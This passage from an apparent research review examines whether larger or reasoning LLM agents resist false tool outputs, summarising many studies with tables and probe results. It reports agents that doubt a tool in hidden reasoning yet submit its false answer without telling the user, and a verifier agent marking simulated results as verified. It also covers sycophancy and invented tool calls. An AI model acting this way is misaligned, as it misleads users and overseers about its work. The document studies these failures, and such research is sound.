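| Gemma 4, 12 and 31 billion | 32 → 27 | 14 → 28 | 11 → 12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano and mini | 36 → 45 | 11 → 23 | 56 → 46 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 and 120 billion | 28 → 35 | 9 → 15 | 47 → 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and 3.7 flash | 20 → 15 | 47 → 55 | 18 → 7 |

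In search, the larger model lost more right answers in four of the six pairs, even though its override rate was lower in three of those four. For example, GPT-5.4 mini answered 67.8% of the questions correctly without the tool and had an override rate of 66.0%, compared with 47.1% and 76.4% for nano. Mini would have needed an override rate of about 53% to lose no more answers than nano.

In all six pairs, the larger model still gave more correct answers with the faulty search tool. However, switching the tool off would help the larger model more than the smaller one in four of the pairs. Wang and Vemuri's oracle gap widened with model size for a similar reason.

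The estimated loss fell in four of the six pairs with the code executor and in four of six with the sub-agent. With the code executor, the smaller models could already do most of the sums, so the larger ones had few additional right answers to lose, and a lower override rate made more difference. More capable models tend to lose more where extra size brings many new right answers and only slightly more resistance to wrong tool outputs, but they do not lose more in general.

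The estimates assume that the false output reaches the agent on every question, which overstates the loss for models that search less often. The estimates also combine accuracy averaged over single attempts with an override rate measured on questions the model got right at least twice in three tries. Small differences, such as Gemma's with the code executor, are not meaningful.

The loss may also peak and then decline as models improve, since *a* cannot exceed 100% while *V* can keep falling. The estimated loss for the full GPT-5.4 model was 27% on Yang and colleagues' smaller set of 90 questions. This was less than for either mini or nano, although the question sets differ.

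*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, within a single model, tools do most of their damage where the model's own answer already had better support than the tool could be expected to provide. A stronger model should have more such answers, so it needs to be more selective about when it relies on tools just to avoid losing more of them.

### When only one result is wrong

Zhang and colleagues' searches kept returning misleading results, and Yang and colleagues' tools stayed wrong however often the agent consulted them. Many real tool errors are isolated, and there is better evidence that stronger agents handle these better. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only the first search result, GPT-4o held up much better than Qwen2.5-7B, but GPT-4o still collapsed when the bad results continued.

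Even the Qwen model could recover under some conditions. In one test, where its first search led to a misleading page but later searches worked normally, it scored 39.1. This was well above its fallback and only 5.7 points below its score when all searches were faithful. The result is hard to reconcile with the finding that a single corrupted first result caused a large share of the total damage to the same model. The two tests may have used different kinds of misleading text.

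*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, used HotpotQA runs in which an agent had originally succeeded. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. Across 3,175 runs with three models, GPT-4.1 still reached the right answer 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of error, compared with 71% to 78% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Both models started from 100% because every run had originally succeeded, so GPT-4.1 lost less accuracy. But the models come from different developers, so the difference cannot be attributed to size.

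Agents reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged, but in 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. They often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually failed to notice wrong evidence if it was well written. An agent can recover without acknowledging the error because a later search happens to return the right fact, or because it remembers the answer. A high recovery rate therefore does not show that the agent recognised the error, and the same agent might do much worse if the later searches were wrong too.

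The mathematics test by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also gave both models the same amount to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored 100% with working tools. The researchers compared four ways of running the agents when one result was wrong:

| Checking policy | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No dedicated check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Forced reflection | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
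| Optional check by a different mathematical method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Sonnet's lead without a dedicated check is uncertain because the test was so small, and the lead almost disappeared when both models could ask a fresh copy to review a result. The study is therefore weak evidence that the stronger model resists wrong results better.

The checking policy made a larger difference than the model. Under forced reflection, after the agent first submitted an answer, the program asked it to check its reasoning, tool use and answer, and then submit again. Both models recovered completely, partly because the tool was wrong only once. In 11 of the 55 graded runs, the agent repeated the same call after the wrong result and received the true value. In another 39, it made a different call, and in five it made no further call. Repeating the call would not have helped with Yang and colleagues' code executor,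 which applied the same error every time.

The optional checks helped less because the agents seldom used them. They asked for a fresh review in 7 of 54 runs and used the different method in 19 of 55, though they sometimes checked results in other ways. With the optional reviewer available, agents that checked in any way always reached the right answer, while those that didn't check reached it in only 6 of 17 runs. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of checking, since agents may check mainly when an error is easy to see. With forced reflection, each model wrongly flagged a correct tool output on one of 31 problems, but neither lost accuracy as a result.

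### When the agent cannot fall back on memory

These mathematics problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and a capable model may remember many of the Wikipedia facts behind HotpotQA. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, removed this advantage by inventing four small webs with 15,476 articles about fictional laws, companies and events. They also discarded any question that GPT-5 could answer in at least two of four tries without searching. In the misleading condition, they placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results and left all the true articles in place.

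| Model | Normal search | One false article | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 46.9 | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 31.7 | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 30.7 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 23.4 | 86% |

GPT-5 lost the most points but still had the highest score, and it lost a smaller share of its right answers than o1 or GPT-4o did. The share lost did not fall steadily as models got stronger, since o3 lost a smaller share than GPT-5. Points lost can be a misleading measure of resistance, because a model with a very low score has little to lose. With normal search, o4-mini answered only 0.3% of questions correctly, so the false article could hardly lower its score.

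In one question, the agent had to find the maximum penalty under a fictional law. At least four articles gave the right figure of $2.5 million, while the false article gave $8.7 million and called the right figure a common mistake. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

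The task was reasonable. The prompt warned agents that some sources might be fabricated and told them to compare several. People using the same search tool answered 98% of a sample of 50 questions correctly under normal conditions and 93% with the false article. GPT-5 made hardly any more calls with the false article present (an average of 6.61, against 6.45 without it), which suggests that it seldom investigated the conflict further.

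One false result did far more damage in the fictional webs than in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, where GPT-4.1 nearly always recovered. The agents in that study had already shown they could find the answer, and some may have known it anyway. In the fictional webs, the false article gave a complete answer before the agent had gathered any competing evidence. A strong agent's resistance to a single error may therefore depend heavily on whether it already has a good alternative answer.

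*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) found an even steeper drop in tasks that chain several simulated tools, such as one that looks up a price and another that sends an email. With working tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks, and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 completed 41.5%. When a tool returned a well-formed but wrong result on its first call, completion fell to 5.75% for Sonnet and 6.25% for Qwen. Sonnet lost about 71 points and Qwen about 35, so the stronger model's advantage disappeared.

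Agents should have been able to notice many of these wrong results. Some contradicted themselves, violated physical laws or lacked required fields. A second call would have returned the right data. But the prompt told agents never to replace a tool result with their own knowledge, so an agent that doubted a result had to call the tool again, find another tool or stop. The test therefore measures whether agents seek better evidence more than whether they keep a right answer.

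Zhu and colleagues also estimated the effect of size across six open-weight models. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in tasks completed with working tools, but only 4.88 points in the rate of recovery from tool faults. If that pattern is right, completing tasks with working tools improves faster with size than recovering from faulty ones. The estimate is rough because it pools models from several developers and counts both wrong results and explicit error messages as tool faults.

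When the prompt warned that tools might return unexpected data and explained how to respond, task completion when a tool temporarily returned a wrong result rose from 5.75% to 27.75% for Sonnet and from 6.75% to 43.25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model improved only from 6.25% to 7.5%. Some stronger models could apparently detect many more of these errors than they did by default.

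### Losses across a wider range of models

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested about two dozen model configurations with a mixture of tool faults, including failed calls, missing data, wrong facts and irrelevant text. A language model generated the faults from a prompt they tuned to disrupt a strong agent while keeping the tasks solvable.

In a rough comparison on τ²-bench, a set of conversational tasks with tools, stronger agents lost a smaller share of their score to tool faults than weaker agents did, but about as many points. Nine configurations completed at least 70% of tasks when the tools had no faults, and eleven completed fewer than 60%. Faults lowered the scores of both groups by an average of about 22 points, which was about 29% of the stronger group's original score and 40% of the weaker group's.

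On the search questions, however, which came from HotpotQA and a similar data set, the stronger agents lost more. Eight configurations that scored at least 44% without faults lost about 10 points on average, while seven that scored below 30% lost about 4. The stronger group also lost a slightly larger share of its fault-free score, 22% against 17%. In Yang and colleagues' search test, too, models with more right answers tended to lose more of them.

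Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, but they base this mainly on comparing models that reason at length with models that do not. They also mix several kinds of tool fault, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of misplaced trust. Failed calls did the most damage, and an agent that cannot get the data it needs may fail even if it judges its tools well.

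## Does more reasoning make an agent more sceptical?

Most of the comparisons so far are between smaller and larger models. A model can also become more capable without getting larger, by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Extra reasoning might make an agent more sceptical by letting it redo a sum or compare a search result with what it learned in training. But it might just produce a longer justification for accepting whatever the tool returned.

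### The same models with and without thinking

Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without thinking. The table gives percentages under plausible corruption, and the first figure in each pair is for the model without thinking.

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, 30 billion | 81.9 → 63.1 | 42.2 → 32.5 | 52.2 → 39.4 |
| Adoption, 235 billion | 75.7 → 57.7 | 38.6 → 35.5 | 37.9 → 19.2 |
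| Override, 30 billion | 75.2 → 38.5 | 21.5 → 24.0 | 52.2 → 37.0 |
| Override, 235 billion | 66.4 → 44.1 | 21.4 → 22.7 | 34.0 → 17.0 |

Thinking lowered adoption of false results in all six comparisons. In search, it lowered adoption by 18 to 19 points, about three times as much as a nearly eightfold increase in parameters did. The smaller model with thinking therefore adopted fewer false search results than the larger one without it. With the code executor, thinking and parameter count had about equally large effects.

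Thinking raised the models' accuracy without tools by only 2 to 3 points, so better memory cannot explain the fall in search. Each model probably knew the answers to much the same questions with and without thinking, which makes its two override rates easier to compare than those of a small and a large model. Adoption also fell most where the models had most reason to trust their memory. Thinking cut the smaller model's adoption from 77.5% to 45.2% on facts that never change, but only from 82.8% to 76.8% on fast-changing facts.

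Estimated as in the previous section, the share of all search questions on which a false result replaced a right answer fell from about 32% to 17% in the smaller model and from 36% to 25% in the larger one.

In arithmetic, thinking seems to have helped mainly where the model could work out the answer without a tool. With thinking, the smaller model accepted wrong addition results 8.0% of the time, down from 36.7%, but for exponentiation the rate fell only from 58.7% to 54.7%. Most of the improvement came on wrong results that had the right sign, which an agent can reject only by estimating the answer. The models already rejected most results with the wrong sign without thinking.

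The one exception was when the executor's errors were larger, and so should have been easier to catch. The smaller model adopted slightly more of these larger errors with thinking (30.9%) than without (26.8%), though the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.08). The larger model's adoption fell by half.

Thinking did not lower override rates for the sub-agent's replaced claims, which an agent cannot check by recalculation when it has not read the document. The rates rose slightly, but this means little because the models could state the true claim unaided for only about a quarter to a third of the 45 documents. For false claims added to an otherwise accurate summary, override rates fell with thinking, from 20.9% to 4.2% in the smaller model and from 13.7% to 10.9% in the larger.

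These results come from one model family, and the thinking versions may differ from the others in training as well as in how much they write. In other families, reasoning does not guarantee that a model will resist false tool outputs. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.7 flash both ran at medium reasoning effort, but GPT-5.4 mini adopted 48.8% of plausible false results from the code executor, while Gemini 3.7 flash adopted 8.3%.

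Lower adoption and override rates also do not establish better discernment, because a model that rejected every tool output would have them too. Yang and colleagues do not report how accurate the Qwen3 thinking models were when the tools worked correctly. Those models may have rejected correct results as well, as the mathematics models that Xu and colleagues studied sometimes did with correct code results. The mathematics models also reason at length, and in 40% to 60% of their wrong answers, the reasoning contradicted the tool. But Xu and colleagues did not compare them with models that reason less, so their study does not show that reasoning caused them to overrule the tool.

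### Doubts that do not reach the answer

When an agent adopts a false result, its reasoning trace offers some evidence of whether it noticed anything wrong. For runs that ended with the false answer, Yang and colleagues had another language model record whether the agent questioned the tool output in its final reasoning and whether that reasoning contained the correct value.

| Runs that adopted the false answer | Mentioned a conflict | Mentioned the correct value | Warned the user |
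|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30 billion, search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 1 of 731 |
| Qwen3 235 billion, search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0 of 670 |
| Qwen3 30 billion, code executor | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0 of 355 |
| Qwen3 235 billion, code executor | 96.0% | 64.2% | 12 of 173 |

With the code executor, both models nearly always mentioned a conflict, and in most runs they had also written down the right answer. If each model had submitted the correct value whenever that value appeared in its reasoning, the adoption rate would have been about 11% instead of 39% for the smaller model, and about 7% instead of 19% for the larger one. These figures are optimistic because they count correct values that the model mentioned without endorsing. Still, they suggest that much of the remaining over-reliance in arithmetic came from models doubting the tool's answer but submitting it anyway.

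The models' choice is defensible. A Python interpreter almost never gets a multiplication wrong, while a language model calculating without a tool often does. When the two disagree, the model should normally trust the interpreter, and the prompt also told it to use the tool to solve the problem. This defence gets weaker if the model repeats its calculation and keeps getting the same value. It also does not excuse the model's failure to mention the discrepancy. The model could have added a comment before the required answer line, and a user would want to know that it had calculated a different number.

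Warnings were rare in most other models too. Across all kinds of corruption in search and the code executor, 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content contained a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted false content. Excluding Muse Glimmer, the overall rate was 1.5%. Muse Glimmer's high adoption rate in search therefore somewhat overstates the harm, since a reader who sees the warning can check the answer.

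GPT-5.4 nano and mini appeared to notice much less. Among runs that adopted a false code result, 13.8% of nano's and 4.1% of mini's mentioned a conflict, and less than 1% of either model's mentioned the correct value. These rates are not comparable with Qwen's because OpenAI's interface returned only summaries of the reasoning, which can easily leave out a passing doubt, and some runs had no readable summary. For the two Gemini models, only eight of the 289 runs that adopted a false code result had a readable summary, which is too few to interpret.

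The high Qwen rates also need some discounting. Three people checked 403 of the search traces and decided by majority vote that about 16% of the conflicts flagged by the automatic reader were not conflicts. The conflict label also covers remarks about rounding or formatting. Thinking models often express doubt whether or not a tool has failed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that they acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses, compared with 4% to 28% for the models without reasoning training. Yang and colleagues do not report how often their models questioned correct outputs.

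Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its results were wrong than when they were right, which suggests that the doubts were more than a habit. Habit also would not explain why models wrote down the correct value.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between doubt and action when models weighed claims from people rather than tools. They showed models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source gave a margin of error far too narrow for its sample of 2,400. When asked to review that claim alone, three Claude 4.5 models identified the flaw every time, but they also criticised every valid claim. In the chat, they questioned it in only 15% to 29% of their reasoning traces, and when they did, they still endorsed the source 48% to 77% of the time.

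In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious and then decided to give the source significant weight. It estimated retention at 52% to 55%, close to the source's 49% and far from the other sources' 82%. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that crediting the source for a sound method was sensible. But adding impossible statistics to the description of the method made the claim more persuasive, when it should have made the claim less persuasive.

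Longer tasks give agents more chances to act on a doubt, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents seldom did so. In 68 of the failed runs it analysed, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure became visible. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 they acknowledged it but carried on as before. One agent, whose job was to verify results, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often such evidence prevents a failure.

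### What a probe can show

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt in the models' internal activity. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish correct code results from corrupted ones using a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They took the activations from just after the first result arrived, before the model wrote anything more. They used only runs in which the model went on to accept the result, so the probes could not succeed just by predicting whether the model would accept it.

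The probes scored 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 31B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So even when a model accepted a wrong result, its activations differed systematically from those after a correct one. This does not establish that the models knew which results were wrong.

The probes may have detected something other than wrongness, because a probe can use any feature that correlates with its training labels. The corrupting software multiplied every number in the program's output, which may have left unusual digits or extra decimal places. The two groups also contained different kinds of problems, because Gemma accepted correct results on all 300 problems but never accepted a wrong sum or remainder under plausible corruption.

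Even if the activations contain information about errors, the model may not use it. To show that a model uses that information, researchers have to change it and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this, and the results varied by model.

Pradhan and Goley applied a harder test, training probes on one subject and testing them on another. When the models read a statistical claim alone, probes for impossible numbers averaged 0.87 in one model and 0.88 in the other, on a measure that also credits a consistently reversed signal. In the four-source chat, the averages fell to 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance, so the models' internal signal of a bad number was hard to find where it would have been useful. Yang and colleagues tested their probes on new problems of the same kind, so their results don't show whether the signal would carry over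 to a search result or a summary.

### Loud and quiet failures

The Qwen results suggest that reasoning makes agents more sceptical, but an October 2026 experiment suggests the opposite. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared three models that reason before acting with three from the same families that do not. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3.

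The agents worked through 24 tasks from an existing benchmark, in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. In most trials, Kraishan introduced one fault, after which the tools worked normally. Three kinds of fault were loud, meaning they produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, which was quiet, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

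Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694 of them, excluding those in which a planned fault did not occur. Another language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read the tool call, the result and the agent's response, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| Tool result | Treated as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1 |
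| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2 |
| Correct result | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5 |

Agents reported problems at almost the same rate for all three loud faults, from 91.2% to 91.6%, although the faults required different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content of the result. The agents did notice some wrong values, since they reported problems 32 percentage points more often for wrong values than for correct results. But they also reported problems in about a quarter of trials where the call had succeeded, so some apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms.

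The next table compares the models within each family across all four faults, listing the non-reasoning version first. *Replanning* means the agent's next action differed from the one that had failed. *Recovery* means the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run of the same model.

| Family | Noticed the fault | Replanned | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.2% → 82.0% | 70.8% → 75.2% | 68.3% → 66.5% |
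| DeepSeek | 82.5% → 78.6% | 65.9% → 74.6% | 42.1% → 38.9% |
| Qwen3 | 84.0% → 67.5% | 74.8% → 92.6% | 46.6% → 44.2% |

Overall, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and replanned 10.4 points more often, while recovery hardly changed. Qwen3 shows the clearest differences. Claude's gap in noticing depends on the statistical method, DeepSeek's could be chance, and neither family's difference in replanning is reliable on its own. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

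Replanning did not lead to more recoveries. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the agent responded to an error in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but it never fully removed the error. This is perhaps because it typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the error.

Kraishan's recovery measure is also a poor guide to deference. It compares only the final state of the environment, so an agent that tells the user a wrong account balance without acting on it counts as having recovered. The measure is noisy too, since two runs of the same model without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The recovery rate after a plausible wrong value was 60.4%, which is within the ordinary variation between runs.

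Adding a one-line instruction to check each result made no clear difference. Kraishan tried this only with the two Claude versions, whose detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The forced reflection that helped Claude models in the previous section's mathematics test was a stronger measure.

### Can both results be right?

Kraishan's findings on Qwen3 seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. Thinking made the model much less likely to adopt a false search result in one experiment, but much less likely to notice a fault in the other. Because both experiments used Qwen3, a difference between model families cannot explain the conflict.

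Part of the answer is probably that the two experiments measured different things. Kraishan judged noticing from what the agent said, so an agent that spotted a problem but didn't mention it counted as not having noticed. Yang and colleagues' Qwen models often questioned a result in their reasoning but didn't tell the user. If the judge in Kraishan's experiment saw only the visible replies, it would have recorded many such cases as misses. Expressing doubts in a separate reasoning section may make a model less likely to repeat them in its reply.

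Most of the faults in Kraishan's comparison were also obvious, with plausible wrong values making up only about 29% of the trials with a fault. The paper does not report the gap between reasoning and other models for those trials alone. An agent that sees a timeout and tries another tool without mentioning it has responded well, but it would lower the measured rate of noticing and raise the rate of replanning, which is the pattern Kraishan found.

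The tasks differed as well. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, the agent could redo the arithmetic or recall stable facts. An agent cannot recall the balance in a simulated account, so it can catch a wrong value only by comparing it with something earlier in the task, such as a fuel level that exceeds the size of the tank. Kraishan also limited the reasoning models to 2,048 tokens of thinking, while Yang and colleagues allowed outputs of up to 24,000 tokens in search.

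None of these explanations has direct support yet. An experiment could settle the question by running one model with and without thinking on the same plausible but wrong values, and recording the doubts in its reasoning, the warnings in its reply and its final answer. Yang and colleagues measured whether the false content reached the answer, so for now their results are the better evidence on deference. Kraishan's results are more useful for showing that users cannot count on a reasoning model to mention a problem.

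### Inventing tools

Some research finds that reasoning also makes agents more prone to *tool hallucination*, in which a model calls a tool that does not exist or uses an irrelevant one. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026; preprint October 2025) wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. The model had no tools in one test and only an unsuitable one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that it could not do the task.

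Models trained or set to reason hallucinated tools more often in every pair tested. With thinking switched on, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8% when it had no tools and from 46.6% to 50.7% when it had an unsuitable one. For Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, the rate rose from 1.0% to 4.4% with no tools and from 15.5% to 21.3% with an unsuitable one. When no tools were available, the increase was smaller in a larger model. The thinking version of Qwen3 hallucinated 26 percentage points more often than the ordinary version at 4 billion parameters, and about 2 points more often at 235 billion.

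To separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training in general, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. When the model had no tools, its hallucination rate was 34.8% before training, 41.4% after training to act directly, and 90.2% after training to reason before acting. Training on school mathematics, without tools, also raised the rate.

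Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase in hallucination to the reasoning step. But the model that reasoned first also learned the tool tasks much better, scoring 0.45 on a held-out set compared with 0.28 for the model that acted directly. It may have hallucinated more partly because it had learned more thoroughly that calling tools earns a reward.

This evidence bears only indirectly on deference, because the tests measured whether models invented or misused tools and never gave them a real tool result to accept or reject. It fits Kraishan's observation that reasoning models act more readily. An agent can become readier both to call a nonexistent tool and to reject a false result from a real one, as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did with thinking enabled.

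## Why might scale alone not bring discernment?

Agents with larger models or longer reasoning have not reliably learned when to distrust a tool, and no study has isolated the reason. There are at least five possible explanations, and several could be true at once, but they imply different things about whether making models larger will eventually solve the problem.

### Using a tool takes skill

Deference may rise with scale among small models only because the larger ones are better at calling tools and copying the results. If so, the rise should disappear when the software handles most of the tool call.

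A side experiment by Varlamov and colleagues fits this prediction. They took questions that each model had answered correctly from memory and had a tool return the same answer. The models therefore had no reason to doubt the tool, and any failure to give its answer reflected trouble with the procedure. When the software dictated which tool to call and in what format, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all gave the tool's answer every time. When the models had to decide whether to call the tool and write the call themselves, they gave that answer 58%, 98% and 98% of the time, respectively. The smallest model never called the tool under that procedure, so its 58% came from memory. Wang and Vemuri found almost the same pattern at these three sizes, although Varlamov and colleagues had only 33 test cases for the smallest model.

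This skill can come from training as well as size. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave the tool's answer 99% of the time when the software dictated the call, but only 33% when it could call freely. It often wrote true-or-false settings as text, which the tool rejected. A version that another developer trained for tool use reached 96% when calling freely.

Lack of skill with tools can explain why deference rises with scale among small models, but not why it stays high in models that use tools well. It may not explain all of the rise, either. Wang and Vemuri's 1.5-billion-parameter agent called its tools about as often as the larger agents did, so something after the call lowered its agreement with the tool outputs.

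### Do larger models follow their context more readily?

Larger models may be better at using whatever is in the prompt, including false statements. If so, they should accept more tool outputs, both correct and incorrect, and *D* need not improve. Research since 2021 has found effects of model size in both directions.

The earliest of these results contradicts the idea. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5 language models to answer questions from a passage, then changed the answer in the passage. In one example, they replaced Germany with Taiwan as the country the United States declared war on in 1917. Among the cases where a model gave either the original answer or the substitute, they measured the share where it gave the original. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, this share rose from under 15%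 at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Larger models followed the passage less, which the researchers considered a fault because they wanted models to answer from the passage.

Two years later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported a contrasting result. Google researchers showed models examples with reversed labels, so that positive sentences were labelled "negative". Small models kept labelling new sentences in the ordinary way. The accuracy of a larger OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it had mostly adopted the reversed labels. A later study, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), found that small models still could not adopt reversed labels. Their answers matched those labels about 52% of the time on two sentiment tasks, close to chance.

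However, following reversed labels is reasonable because the examples show how the user wants the task done, whereas a tool output only claims that something is true. Instruction tuning also weakened the effect. With fully reversed labels, accuracy fell as low as 31% for PaLM models without instruction tuning but did not fall below chance for the tuned versions.

The third line of work concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency to repeat a user's views. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same in PaLM, where sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. The questions asked for opinions and had no objectively correct answer, so agreeing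 with the user did not require a model to abandon a correct answer.

Newer studies have found conflicting trends in sycophancy as models get larger. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) challenged models after they had answered factual questions and found that sycophancy rose with size in the Qwen family and did not fall in Llama 2. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models held their position for more turns and changed it less often.

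There is therefore no general law that larger models follow their context more. In most of the family pairs Yang and colleagues tested, the larger model followed tool outputs less. Varlamov and colleagues' comparison of two Llama models is consistent with a weaker version of the idea. When the larger model didn't know the answer itself, it accepted more outputs than the smaller one, whether they were right or wrong. Readiness to follow the context could therefore grow with scale but be hidden by a faster growth in knowledge.

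### Training with tools that are usually right

A model that learns to use tools from examples in which the tools are right gets no training in when to doubt them. Most tool-use benchmarks also assume correct outputs, as Yang and colleagues point out, so scepticism doesn't raise a developer's scores, and Soni's benchmark penalises it. If this is why models defer, deference should depend on how often tools were wrong in training, and a larger model trained in the same way should defer about as much as a smaller one.

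Longpre and colleagues provide direct evidence, though from models that read passages rather than tool outputs. Models they trained on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often, later relied more on memory when a passage contradicted it. To produce the opposite effect, they added altered passages to the training data and taught the model to give the altered answer. On questions with familiar answers, the share of original answers fell from 27% to 2%.

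The second result shows how completely training can determine which source a model follows. The first result has another possible explanation. A model trained on unhelpful passages has to memorise more answers, so it may have relied on memory because its memory was better, not because it had learned to distrust the passages.

Yang and colleagues tested this more directly on agents. They fine-tuned three models on 194 successful search runs in which every result was correct, then measured how often the models adopted plausible false results. Adoption rose by 12 points in GPT-OSS (20 billion parameters), fell by 6 points in Gemma 4 (31 billion) and did not clearly change in Qwen3 (30 billion). This suggests that training on reliable tools does not always increase deference. But 194 runs are very few, and these models could already use tools. A Qwen model also wrote all the examples, which may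 have suited the other two models less well.

Comparing a model before and after its developer turns it into an assistant also tests the explanation. Varlamov and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, though only one wording gave usable results for both versions. With that wording, the base model kept 20.6% of its right answers when a tool gave a wrong one, while the instruction-tuned model kept 9.3%. When the false answer was much further from the truth, the base model kept about 41%, but the tuned model did not improve significantly. Tuning seems to have removed some of the base model's resistance to wrong tool outputs.

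Much of the deference was there before tuning, since the base model still gave up four in five right answers for plausible false ones. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, which tested 13 versions of models from five lines of development. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and each ranked sources in the same order as its tuned descendants. Dropping an answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models and appeared after tuning. A tool output resembles a claim in the prompt more than a user's objection, so deference to tool outputs probably starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. Later training on reliable tools may strengthen this deference but is unlikely to be its only source.

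### The authority of the tool format

Models may also trust a statement more because it comes from a tool. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving six models the same kinds of false content in three forms: as a tool result, as information from the user, and as text under the heading "Context". The table gives average adoption rates in percent.

| | Tool output | From the user | Under a context heading |
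|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Sub-agent | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Code executor | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The models accepted two in five false calculations from a code executor and almost none from a user. They still seem to have used the user's numbers when those were right, because their accuracy was about 97% when the user supplied the correct result, compared with an average of about 86% when the same models worked alone. This is a rough comparison across separate runs, but it suggests that the models had considerable discernment in arithmetic and often failed to use it when the number came from a tool.

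Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions differed in more than format. The prompt with the executor told the model to use the tool, while the prompt without a tool told it to solve the problem itself. If the researchers kept that second instruction when the user supplied a number, obedience alone could account for much of the gap. The executor also gave the model better evidence, because a model that has written a program and run it twice with the same result has more reason to believe the number than one that was given it by a user.

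For search and the sub-agent, the tool format made little difference, and models adopted false search results slightly more often under the context heading. Gemma 4 31B differed sharply from the average, adopting 66.0% of false search results that it had found itself but 83.7% of those that came from the user. If models gave special authority to tools in general, it should have adopted more of the results it found itself. Models may instead have learned that code interpreters in particular are almost never wrong.

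Varlamov and colleagues ran a tighter comparison, keeping the question, the returned value and the answer format the same but replacing the description of a tool call with a statement that the model had retrieved a snippet from a document search. When both the model's own answer and the returned value were wrong, Qwen2.5 7B repeated the false value 35 percentage points less often with the snippet wording, and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B did so 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change. Llama also followed right values 12 points less often, so it was following returned values less in general. Qwen followed right values 25 points less often, so only part of its drop in repeating false values was selective.

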